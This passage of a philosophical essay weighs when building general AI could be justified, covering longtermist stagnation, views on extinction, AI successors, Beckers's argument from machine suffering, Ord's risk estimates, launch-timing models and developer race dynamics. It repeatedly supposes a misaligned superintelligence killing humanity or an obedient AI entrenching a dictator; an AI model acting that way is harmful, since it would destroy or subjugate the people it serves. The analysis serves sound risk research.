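If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of decades in building general AI would be trivial. But if humanity needs general AI to achieve most of its potential, a permanent ban would lose most of the future's value, just as extinction would.

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares extinction with a future in which people are too afraid of AI to develop it. (Longtermists think that future people matter, that there could be a vast number of them, and that what we do now can affect how their lives go.) In this future, humanity survives another 100,000 years, with people living about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. They never settle other planets. The author supposes that this would achieve a ten-millionth of one percent of humanity's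 potential, compared with perhaps 50% if advanced AI went well. By that measure, stagnation is hardly better than extinction, and it would also count as an existential catastrophe because the loss would be permanent.

Taken at face value, these figures support a gamble that few people would accept. If stagnation is worth a billionth as much as the best future and success is worth half as much, then building is better than never building as long as humanity has more than a one in 500 million chance of surviving it. That gamble is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

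The factual premise is doubtful as well. The author admits that a good long-term future might not need every technology on the post's list, and claims only that the chance of such a future without AI is practically nil. One of the author's reasons is that AI could speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia. But a longtermist has no reason to mind waiting millennia, because they're a tiny part of a billion years. The argument needs projects that people could *never* complete without general AI, even with narrower AI systems and thousands of years. Settling other stars might be one, but nobody knows.

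The post is on firmer ground when it warns that a pause makes permanent stagnation more likely. A temporary ban could harden into a permanent one, through habit, fear or a government that finds it useful. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction and that a ban would give researchers time to cut it to 5%. If *y* is the chance that the ban never ends, and stagnation is worth almost nothing, the ban is still better as long as

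(1 − y) × 0.95 > 0.80

which means that *y* must be below about 16%. If the risk would fall only from 10% to 5%, *y* must be below about 5%. A longtermist can therefore support a ban but has good reason to insist that it set out how it would end.

Even the best-known opponents of building general AI seem to agree that a ban should end at some point. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, but Bostrom notes that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition.

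People who aren't longtermists have less reason to fear stagnation. *Existential risk is badly named*, another forum post, recommends discussing stagnation separately from extinction, because extinction is bad on many more moral theories. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived to 80, about ten trillion people would live and die over those 100,000 years of stagnation. A view of human interests would be strange if it counted their lives as nearly as great a failure as the death of everyone now alive.

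### Three positions on extinction

Philosophers who agree that extinction by superintelligence would be terrible can disagree about why. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of longtermism, distinguishes the process of *going* extinct from the state of *being* extinct, like the difference between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

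On **equivalence views**, how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. A superintelligence that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because none could kill more people, but the empty world afterwards would add nothing to the harm. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. Equivalence views leave the argument against building intact, since premise 2 is about the interests of the people who would die. But they give no special weight to the last 1% of deaths, so anyone who holds them needs another reason to refuse Bostrom's trade of extinction risk for longer lives. One such reason is consent, and another is that knowing nobody will come after you could itself be terrible to live through, as it is for the narrator of Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*.

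On **further-loss views**, humanity's absence after extinction is bad in addition to the deaths. Parfit held such a view, as did Bostrom in 2003, and so do people who care about unfinished science or about art that nobody would be left to see. For them, extinction might be vastly worse than eight billion deaths, which supports a much lower threshold for acceptable risk. Those who also want humanity to reach the stars have a reason to fear a permanent ban, but those who mainly want humanity to continue do not.

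The two positions disagree about extinction in which nobody dies early. For example, a superintelligence might persuade everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last person would die peacefully about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, while further-loss theorists would call it an immense tragedy. The argument against building doesn't directly cover this case, because its first premise is about a system that kills people.

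**Pro-extinctionists** think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy so much of the natural world. In a survey of 183 Americans that The Psychologist describes, almost 80% thought extinction would be bad. Some of the rest may have disagreed, or they may simply have been unsure. Most pro-extinctionists wouldn't welcome a deadly superintelligence. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by having no more children, and he rejects killing. A developer who gambles with other people's lives can't claim the support of such people, only that of a fringe that favours killing everyone.

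### Could AI carry on without us?

The impersonal case for waiting has a weak point, which is that a superintelligence would still exist after killing everyone, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave nobody to build a future. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that such AIs could go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies, so human extinction wouldn't necessarily mean the loss of all future moral value. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk allows for this, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to humans. If the AIs' lives were as good as ours would have been, the calculation that made one percentage point worth 10 million years would no longer apply.

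Some people in the industry find the prospect attractive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that human extinction would be OK if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter for survival. These figures are his own impression and shouldn't carry much weight.

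The article blames utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. If AIs could be far happier than humans with the same resources, a strict utilitarian would give the resources to the AIs. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* replies that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would also have found its conclusions unwelcome. That is a fair point, but impartiality required slave owners to stop harming people, not to let someone kill their children.

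Even a utilitarian needn't want humans to go extinct. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which very happy AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium, but this understates its size, because 0.01% of the 10^13 stars in the supercluster Bostrom discusses is a billion stars. The article's better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. Someone who thinks AI happiness matters most may accept a risk of human extinction without wanting it to happen.

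Nobody can say whether AI successors would have lives worth living. A system could be brilliant at engineering but feel nothing, and it could fill the galaxies with machinery with nobody there to enjoy it. It could also be conscious and miserable. A misaligned system would be an especially poor successor. Anyone who hopes for worthy successors has the same reason as everyone else to wait until developers can control what they are making.

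Even if humanity's machine successors were certain to flourish, an organisation committed to human interests couldn't count that in favour of a risk to humans. Similarly, a trustee who manages money for a group of children betrays them if he gives it to other children who would get more out of it, even though this might increase total happiness. The organisation could honestly announce that it now works for intelligent life in general, but people would then be entitled to stop trusting it with their lives. It can't use the new purpose to justify the risk and still keep its promise to humanity. Redefining "humanity" to include machines wouldn't help, because the people it made the promise to took the word to mean themselves and their descendants.

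Some philosophers give a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on promises or on counting possible future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the idea that we should conserve existing things of value, including humanity. If a museum burned a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting, something would be lost, and perhaps the same is true if happier machines replaced people.

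### Beckers's argument from suffering

A separate case against building AI is that the machines themselves might be miserable. For this reason, Sander Beckers argues in *AAAI* (short for "an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence") that humanity should not try to create a conscious AI. His argument would hold even if AI posed no danger to humans.

He begins by noting that people who fear superintelligence already assume an AI can have a human mental property, such as intelligence, to a degree far beyond any human. If AIs can be conscious, suffering is another such property. No theory explains why a machine could exceed us in intelligence but not in pain, so if superintelligence is possible, "supersuffering" is too. It could happen by accident. A software bug might torment billions of copies of a system before anyone noticed, and because machines run so fast, a few seconds of a failed experiment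 could feel like years.

Beckers then considers what could justify taking the chance:

- *Everything we do might cause extreme suffering eventually.* Even a cure for cancer could keep a future dictator alive. Beckers replies that humanity has no acceptable way to rule out extreme human suffering, but it can be certain of preventing AI suffering by not building conscious AI.
- *The AI might instead feel extreme pleasure.* Beckers answers that causing suffering is worse than causing equal pleasure is good, and that the gap widens as the feelings get stronger. It would be wrong to press a button that was equally likely to break a stranger's leg or to heal one.
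- *Humans would benefit.* He thinks an AI's suffering should count as much as a human's, and there could be so much of it that no likely human benefit would make up for it.

The parallel between intelligence and suffering is the strongest part of Beckers's argument. It challenges anyone who is confident that machines will be far more intelligent than us but dismisses without argument the idea that they could suffer far more. The rest of the argument relies too much on supersuffering being merely possible. Beckers doesn't estimate how likely it is, and a limit of zero risk is as unworkable here as it is for extinction. His reply about certainty doesn't fix this. Being able to rule out a danger completely doesn't show that we must, if the danger is remote and we would have to give up a great deal to rule it out.

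His conclusion is also narrower than outright opposition, because it covers only conscious AI. A general AI might not be conscious, although nobody has a reliable way to tell. In a footnote, Beckers says he could retract the conclusion if people found a way to develop conscious AI that was certain to avoid supersuffering. He is therefore asking for a conditional prohibition too, but alignment wouldn't meet his condition, because a perfectly obedient system that never harmed a human could still be in agony.

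The table assumes that launching now carries a real risk of extinction and that waiting would reduce it.

| View | Build now | Wait | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | Sometimes, if they would gain enough | Usually for years, not centuries | Wrong if AI would greatly lengthen their lives at a tolerable risk |
| All possible future lives count | No, unless other dangers are growing faster than AI is getting safer | Yes, for millennia if necessary | Wrong if most of the future's value depends on AI |
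| Humanity is worth conserving for itself | No | Yes | Acceptable if humanity can survive without AI |
| Extinction would be good, but killing is wrong | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| AI successors matter as much as humans | Only if they would probably flourish and waiting wouldn't improve their chances | Yes, while it makes good successors more likely | Wrong, because they would never exist |
| Beckers, on conscious AI | No | Until a method is certain to prevent supersuffering | Required if nobody finds such a method |

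## When could general AI be justified as protection against a larger catastrophe?

Even people who would wait centuries for a safer AI have a reason to hurry if something else may kill everyone first. Premise 3 allows for this through the larger-catastrophe exception. The danger could be a war, an engineered plague or a less careful developer. Such a danger justifies building general AI only if general AI is the right protection against it.

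### An asteroid on its way

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, with a 90% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. No known way to deflect asteroids would work on one that large, according to *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with Toby Ord about his book *The Precipice*. Suppose also that a company could build a general AI in time. The AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone and, if it didn't, a 50% chance of finding a way to deflect the asteroid.

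If nobody builds the AI, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. If the company builds it, the chance is 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 44%. Most people would want the company to go ahead. Four conditions lie behind that judgement, and changing the details of the story brings out each of them:

- *The other danger is real and worse.* If the asteroid had only a 10% chance of hitting, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving without the AI and a 76% chance with it. The exception also wouldn't apply if the asteroid could destroy a country but not humanity.
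- *General AI would reduce it.* If the asteroid were six months away, engineers might not have time to build even a brilliantly designed rocket. The AI would then only add a second danger, cutting the chance of survival from 10% to 8%.
- *No safer means would do.* A specialised program with the same 50% chance of finding a way, and no chance of killing anyone, would raise the chance of survival to 55%. A safer method doesn't even have to work as well. One with a 40% chance of success would give humanity a 46% chance, which is still better than 44%.
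- *The reduction exceeds the risk added.* With the original asteroid, the AI improves humanity's chances as long as its own risk is below about 82%. Above that, people would do better to take their chances with the asteroid.

The risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural dangers is too low to justify building general AI. *Homo sapiens* has survived these dangers for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the natural risk must therefore be less than about one in 2,000 per century, and he thinks it is closer to one in 10,000. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) set a looser limit of about 1%, because they count only the last 100 centuries. But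 they agree that if humanity dies out in the next century, people will almost certainly have caused it. The case for building general AI as protection therefore has to rest on human-made dangers, which humanity has no long record of surviving.

### Background risk and transition risk

Most dangers don't have a set date, as the asteroid does. If a village lies below a volcano, an eruption is more likely to bury the villagers the longer they stay. They could escape by sea, but the crossing is dangerous too. They would face that danger all at once, and waiting another year doesn't increase it. Waiting may even reduce it if they use the year to build a better boat.

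Background risk is the danger that accumulates each year that general AI is not built, and transition risk is the danger of building it. According to *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the distinction seems to come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the terms "state risk" and "step risk".

A short calculation shows when building is better than never building. It uses four quantities:

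- *p* is the transition risk.
- *s* is the yearly background risk.
- *r* is the share of the background risk that a successful general AI would remove.
- *T* is the number of years over which we compare the two choices.

If nobody builds general AI, the chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−s·T). If someone builds it now, humanity first has to survive the transition and then face whatever background risk remains, so the chance is (1 − p) × e^(−(1−r)·s·T). Building gives the better chance if

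(1 − p) × e^(−(1−r)·s·T) > e^(−s·T)

Dividing both sides by e^(−(1−r)·s·T) and rearranging gives the rule:

p < 1 − e^(−r·s·T)

If general AI removed all the background risk, the limit on *p* would be the chance that something else would have destroyed humanity during those years. If it removed none, no transition risk would be acceptable. If it increased the background risk, *r* would be negative, and even a transition with no risk of its own would leave people less safe.

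### What Ord's estimates imply

The fullest set of estimates for the background risk is Ord's, published in 2020. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, within a century. The table draws on Wiblin and colleagues, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (an Effective Altruism Forum post), and *The Precipice Revisited* (a talk Ord gave in February 2024).

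| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, including dystopia and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | about 1 in 10,000 |
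| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

If the total risk is one in six and AI accounts for one in ten, the other risks come to about 7% a century, or 0.077% a year. The separate entries add up to about 9% only because of rounding. A general AI that removed all the other dangers would be worth building if its transition risk were below about 7%, counting one century of those dangers, or 14%, counting two. If it removed half of them, the limits would be about 4% and 7%.

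Ord puts the risk from AI at 20% if somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, which is above both limits. His overall figure of 10% would pass the test over two centuries, but it is the wrong figure to use here because it already allows for a 50% chance that nobody creates such a thing this century. On Ord's figures, building now beats never building only if the background risk would otherwise stay at its present level for about 290 years.

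The 20% may also be too low for this purpose. The forum post points out that Ord doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He may have left out some of the risk from an AI that obeys a power-hungry owner, or from one that tries to do what people want but makes a disastrous mistake. A fair test would count every way building general AI could end in catastrophe.

The estimates are also very rough. Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI estimates were three times too low, the limit for one century would be a little over 20%, and building general AI would just fall within it. If they were all three times too high, the limit would be about 2.5%. The forum post describes even a factor of three as surprisingly precise for this subject.

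Ord hasn't changed his figures much since. In his 2024 talk, he said that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, while the changes in pandemics and AI pointed in no clear direction. In a podcast from The Generalist, he puts the total risk at roughly one in six.

### How long would the danger last?

The result depends heavily on *T*. If the background risk never fell, humanity would be certain to die out eventually, and almost any gamble would look worth taking. Over 3,000 years, the rule would permit a transition risk of 90%.

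But people are unlikely to spend 3,000 years under the same danger without doing anything else about it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period of high risk can last only a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it. If they halve it every century by means other than general AI, the total background risk never exceeds about 14%, however far ahead we look, and a general AI with a 20% transition risk is never worth building. Bostrom describes a model by Aschenbrenner (2020) in which economic growth can shorten the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk at first, because people spend more on safety as they get richer.

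Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as people invent other powerful technologies. That would strengthen the case for building general AI, at least if it could protect people from those technologies. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, he judged in 2014 that the background risk was low compared with the transition risk from AI.

Kenzi Amodei objects that dangers other than runaway AI may be much worse than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have found no sign of an alien civilisation, so at least one step between the birth of a star and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely hard. Researchers call this step the Great Filter. If it still lies ahead of us, something nearly always stops civilisations like ours. Runaway AI probably isn't the cause, because an AI that colonised space would be as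 visible as its makers would have been.

This helps developers less than it might seem to. The hard step may be behind us, for example in the origin of life, in which case we need no protection from it. If it is ahead, it has also stopped nearly every civilisation that hoped a superintelligence would protect it, because any that succeeded could have spread through space. General AI would then be either very hard to build or poor protection.

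### Binder's rule for when to launch

The comparison so far has been between building now and never building. The villagers could also wait for a better boat. According to a model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom also summarises, people should launch when the chance of success stops growing proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates.

The reasoning is that humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of reaching the launch by a fraction *s*, but it raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Suppose the transition risk falls continuously at 10% a year. When the risk is *p*, the chance of success is 1 − p, and it grows in proportion by 0.1p / (1 − p) a year. Setting this equal to *s* gives the risk at which to launch:

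p = s / (s + 0.1)

If the background risk is Ord's 0.077% a year, people should launch general AI when the transition risk has fallen to about 0.8%. If the transition risk starts at 20%, it takes about 33 years to fall that far. The table shows the chances for other launch dates.

| Launch after | Chance that something else strikes first | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
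| 0 years | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 years | 0.8% | 7.4% | 92% |
| 33 years | 2.5% | 0.8% | 97% |
| 60 years | 4.5% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 100 years | 7.4% | under 0.001% | 93% |

Launching too late lowers the chance of survival much less than launching too early does. Waiting 27 years longer than necessary lowers it by one to two percentage points, while launching immediately lowers it by 17. Even waiting a full century is far better than launching immediately.

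Waiting would still be necessary even if the background risk were much higher. At ten times Ord's figure, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving the century without general AI, but the best launch date would still be about ten years away, when the risk would be about 7%.

The rate at which AI gets safer is a guess, and it matters a great deal. If the transition risk fell by 1% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would be about a century, and the risk at launch would still be 7%. Launching immediately would be best only if the risk fell by less than about 0.3% a year. So a developer who wants to launch now to protect humanity from other dangers has to believe that safety research is almost useless, or that those dangers are far greater than Ord thinks. (The model leaves out the possibility that somebody else launches during the wait.)

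The rule gives a very different answer if we replace the risk of extinction with each person's own risk of death. At Bostrom's figure of 2.5% a year, the limit is 0.025 / 0.125, which is exactly 20%, so people should launch at once. The answers differ because births keep humanity going even as individuals die. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, about 56% of the people now alive would die during a 33-year wait, while humanity would face a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. With the real death rate of about 0.8% a year, people should wait about ten years even under the rule for individuals.

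Only the first answer is relevant to the exception as most people would understand it, because ordinary deaths don't threaten everyone's survival. Someone who considers ageing the larger catastrophe has to rely on the argument from life expectancy instead.

The rule can also lead one government to take a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a nuclear war will destroy its country. By the same formula, it should launch once the transition risk falls below about 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk falls to 0.8%. Safety research can then make people less safe by leading a government to launch too soon. If the risk is 12%, the government waits. If researchers then discover a technique that cuts the risk to 5%, the government launches, and everyone faces a 5% risk they would otherwise have avoided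 for now.

### Could something safer do the same job?

In the asteroid story, a specialised program with a 40% chance of success was a better choice than a general AI with a 50% chance. Specialised tools may also be better against engineered pandemics, the largest specific danger in Ord's table apart from AI.

In his 2024 talk, Ord picks out two tools against pandemics. The first is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Used on waste water, it could reveal a new pathogen by its rapid growth, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. The second is cleaner air, from better filters and from ultraviolet light that kills germs with little harm to people. He thinks good filtration is a large part of why Covid rarely spread on planes. Both tools work against new pathogens, whether natural or engineered, and are hard to turn into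 weapons. They would also reduce colds and flu, so they would be worth having even if there were never a terrible pandemic.

Vaccines can follow once people have slowed the spread. Without general AI, scientists had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years. Governments could also restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more deadly or more infectious to study them. Ord says this research has continued much as before, although credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory.

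Arms control is the obvious alternative to AI for reducing the risk of nuclear war. New START, the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow. But he didn't know of any scientifically established way that a war with the arsenals of the time could cause extinction, which is partly why his estimate was only one in 1,000. At that estimate, a developer who promises only an end to nuclear war could justify a transition risk of at most 0.1% over a century. A promise to prevent all wars between great powers could justify a higher risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such wars add more than one percentage point to the total risk this century, once their indirect effects are included. A 20% transition risk would still be far too high to justify.

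Specialised AI can do some of the same work. Biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program built only to predict protein structures, has since predicted 200 million. This did not require a system that could do nearly all intellectual work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends differential technological development, a general policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

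Specialised AI isn't automatically safe, however. Critch and Krueger argue that an AI system could cause human extinction without being general or reaching human-level intelligence. Bess (2020) argues in *Plan B for Strong AI* that, without effective regulation, a series of small improvements will probably blur the line between narrow and general AI. A company trying to build a better vaccine designer could end up with something much closer to general AI. Anyone who proposes specialised AI as a substitute therefore needs a way to stop it from becoming general.

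Ord sees another possibility in general systems that aren't agents, which would answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Governments could then outlaw agents and keep the benefits of the other systems. He recognised in 2024 that people would probably be able to turn language models into powerful agents, and companies have since done so. A ban would have to stop something that developers already find useful and profitable.

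The best argument for general AI over these substitutes is that it might help against dangers nobody has thought of, the "unforeseen" entry in the table. Nobody can design a filter or negotiate a treaty against such dangers. On Ord's figures, they make up more than a third of the background risk, so the argument is serious. But it is almost impossible to test. Astronomers in any country could check the asteroid's orbit, while a developer who appeals to unforeseen dangers can't show how large they are or that its system would help against them.

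A developer might also reply that nobody is using the safer methods that exist, which is partly true. According to Ord, spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain after Covid and worse in the United States. One foundation had provided about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace, and the field shrank sharply when the foundation withdrew. In 2020, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, according to Wiblin and colleagues.

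Such neglect raises the background risk, and it would be a mistake to compare general AI with protections that will never be built. But it doesn't show that safer protections wouldn't be enough. A surgeon can't justify a dangerous operation by saying that the hospital forgot to order a safer drug if there is still time to order it. Similarly, an organisation that can raise enough money to build general AI could pay for many air filters first. The excuse would be convincing only if people had seriously tried the alternatives and failed, or if the danger were too close for them to try.

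### Could general AI make the other dangers worse?

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and foresee the consequences of large decisions. Critch and Krueger say that safe AI could automate many measures that prevent other catastrophes. Both claims are plausible, but they are about safe AI that people use for protection, and an attacker could use the same abilities.

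Biology is the clearest example of a field where general AI might increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones, largely because someone might design a pathogen to kill everyone. Very few people want to release such a pathogen, and fewer have the skill. Ord warns that language models can give more people the skill, which makes it more likely that someone will have both the skill and the desire. Faster progress in biology could also create new dangers before anyone has prepared for them. A general AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work of a virologist might make both problems worse, unless its developers could reliably stop it from helping with dangerous work.

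*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* mentions that AI could also upset the balance between nuclear powers, even if it does what its makers intended. If AI let a country find its rival's missile submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to strike back and be quicker to fire in a crisis. A country might also attack because it expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently defenceless.

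The protection itself could be dangerous. To prevent anyone from engineering a plague, an AI might have to watch every laboratory in the world, and perhaps every home with the right equipment. Whoever controlled that system could use it to stop a political opponent as easily as a terrorist. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, and Ord counts dystopia among the other human-made dangers. A general AI could remove the risk of an engineered plague while raising the risk of permanent tyranny, so *r* has to include both.

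Timing also matters, because the harm might come before the protection. Suppose a general AI would eventually remove all the background risk, but for its first ten years it made that risk ten times as great by spreading dangerous skills faster than defences. Those ten years would be as dangerous as a century without the AI, so over a century it would not have reduced the background risk, and it would have added its own transition risk.

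## Does the danger that someone else will build it justify building it first?

Developers who say they are protecting humanity often mean protecting it from a rival's general AI. According to the race argument, a careful developer should build general AI first because a less careful one otherwise will. This is the larger-catastrophe exception with a rival in place of the asteroid, so the same conditions apply. The rival must be likely to build something more dangerous, building first must remove more danger than it adds, and there must be no safer way to prevent the catastrophe.

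Rival AI developers watch each other, and each one's decision to build changes what the others do. In this way the danger differs from an asteroid, which doesn't speed up when someone builds a rocket.

### The argument as developers give it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, had called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads the end of that essay as a commitment to racing, because Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless. If Amodei is right that they will, a company that refuses to build general AI changes only who builds it.

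In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a broader account of why Anthropic exists. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company builds AI carefully, publishes its safety methods and attracts good staff by behaving well, so that competitors have to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he claims that a company run this way could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. Any version of the race argument depends on that claim.

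In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. There would be no race if every company kept such a promise and they all agreed on which of them was the safest. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and companies that distrust each other are unlikely to agree on which is safest.

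### When building first lowers the risk

Let *p₁* be the extinction risk from your own system, *p₂* the risk from your rival's, and *q* the chance that the rival builds if you abstain. Abstaining then carries a risk of q × p₂, so building lowers the total risk only if

p₁ < q × p₂

A developer can be much safer than its rival and still increase the danger by building. Suppose your system would carry a 15% risk of extinction and your rival's 25%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival builds when you abstain, abstaining carries a 12.5% risk, and building raises it to 15%. If the chance is 80%, abstaining carries a 20% risk, and building cuts it to 15%. The two choices are equally risky when the chance is 60%.

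With several rivals, *q* is the chance that at least one of them builds general AI. If four rivals would each build it with a probability of 50%, independently, *q* is about 94%. Such a high *q* seems to help the race argument, but the rivals' decisions aren't independent, because each rival is also trying to guess what the others will do.

The rule also holds only if the rival is no longer a danger once you have built your system. Suppose that after your successful launch there is still a 40% chance that the rival builds a system that nobody can stop from doing harm. The chance of surviving both systems is 0.85 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25), or 76.5%. Building first therefore carries a 23.5% risk, compared with 20% for abstaining when *q* is 80%. Building first lowers the risk only if your system cuts the rival's chance from 80% to below about 24%.

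One reason the danger could justify building first, according to Amodei, is that AI systems pointed in the right direction are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a defender can repair software before an attacker finds the hole. It's less clear that a careful company's system could contain a misaligned superintelligence in someone else's data centre, and a private company has no right to shut its competitors down.

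### When every developer thinks it is the safest

People founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Häggström adds that Elon Musk's xAI also began from distrust of OpenAI. Three times, people worried about who was building superintelligence responded by starting another company to build it. They may have been right to do so, since nobody knows how careful DeepMind would have been on its own. But each new company gave the others another reason to think that somebody would build general AI whatever they did.

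A game with two developers, A and B, shows how this can go wrong. Each believes that its own system carries a 15% risk and the other's 25%. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system determines the outcome. The table shows the total risk as A sees it.

| | B builds | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 20% | 15% |
| **A abstains** | 25% | 0% |

If A is sure that B will build, A should build too, because a 20% risk is better than a 25% risk. If A is sure that B will abstain, A should also abstain. If A is unsure, building is better only if A thinks there is more than a 75% chance that B will build. The same reasoning applies to B. Both could therefore end up building, at a risk of 20%, or abstaining, at no risk, and in either case neither would want to change course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its players can reach the better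 result if they can assure each other that they will cooperate.

Häggström instead compares the companies' behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. That comparison fits if the companies also want to win for their own sake. Suppose A would accept an extra 20 percentage points of risk to be first. A would then build even if it knew B wouldn't. But A could no longer claim to be protecting people from B, because B would be no threat.

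A and B can't both be right about which of them is safer. If both systems really carry a 25% risk, the two companies expose the world to that risk while each believes it is reducing the danger. The problem is worse with many possible developers. Those who think their own systems are dangerous tend to stay out, so those who build will tend to be the ones who underestimate their own risk.

Competition can also change the risks themselves. If racing makes both developers less careful and adds five percentage points to each system's risk, the figure in the top left corner rises to 25%. A then can't lower the risk by building, even if B is certain to build. If A's example instead makes B's system as safe as A's, the figure falls to 15%, and building helps whenever *q* is above 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small effect on a rival's caution can determine whether a careful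 company should exist.

Amodei acknowledges a tension: he says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and that its "top" is still far below what safety requires. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can lead the race to the top from second place. The story about the recruits is some evidence that competitors copy good practices, but it doesn't show how much the copying lowers the risk of extinction. That reduction has to be larger than whatever risk Anthropic adds by speeding up the field.

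### What if the rival is a dictatorship?

In the second of his two essays on pace, Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He could be worried about carelessness or about tyranny, and each worry supports the race argument in a different way.

A misaligned superintelligence would kill people in Beijing and San Francisco alike, and Häggström points out that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Anyone who cites the risk of extinction to justify building first therefore has to show that a Chinese developer would be more careless than an American one, and the difference in government is not enough to show that.

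Even a carefully built, aligned AI might keep a dictator and his successors in power forever if it obeyed him. Few people would call that worse than everyone dying, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, a 40% chance of it is as bad as a 20% chance of extinction, and someone could reasonably accept a 15% extinction risk to prevent it. They would also have to count the chance that the winner on their own side becomes a tyrant.

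There are safer ways to stay ahead of a dictatorship than building faster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and better protecting American models from theft. If these measures work, they lengthen the American lead without making any AI more dangerous, and an American company can use that lead to slow down.

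Winning would be difficult even for a government. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, study a scenario in which the United States races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They list seven things the project would have to do:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
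- avoid building a misaligned system
- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent its own leaders from seizing power

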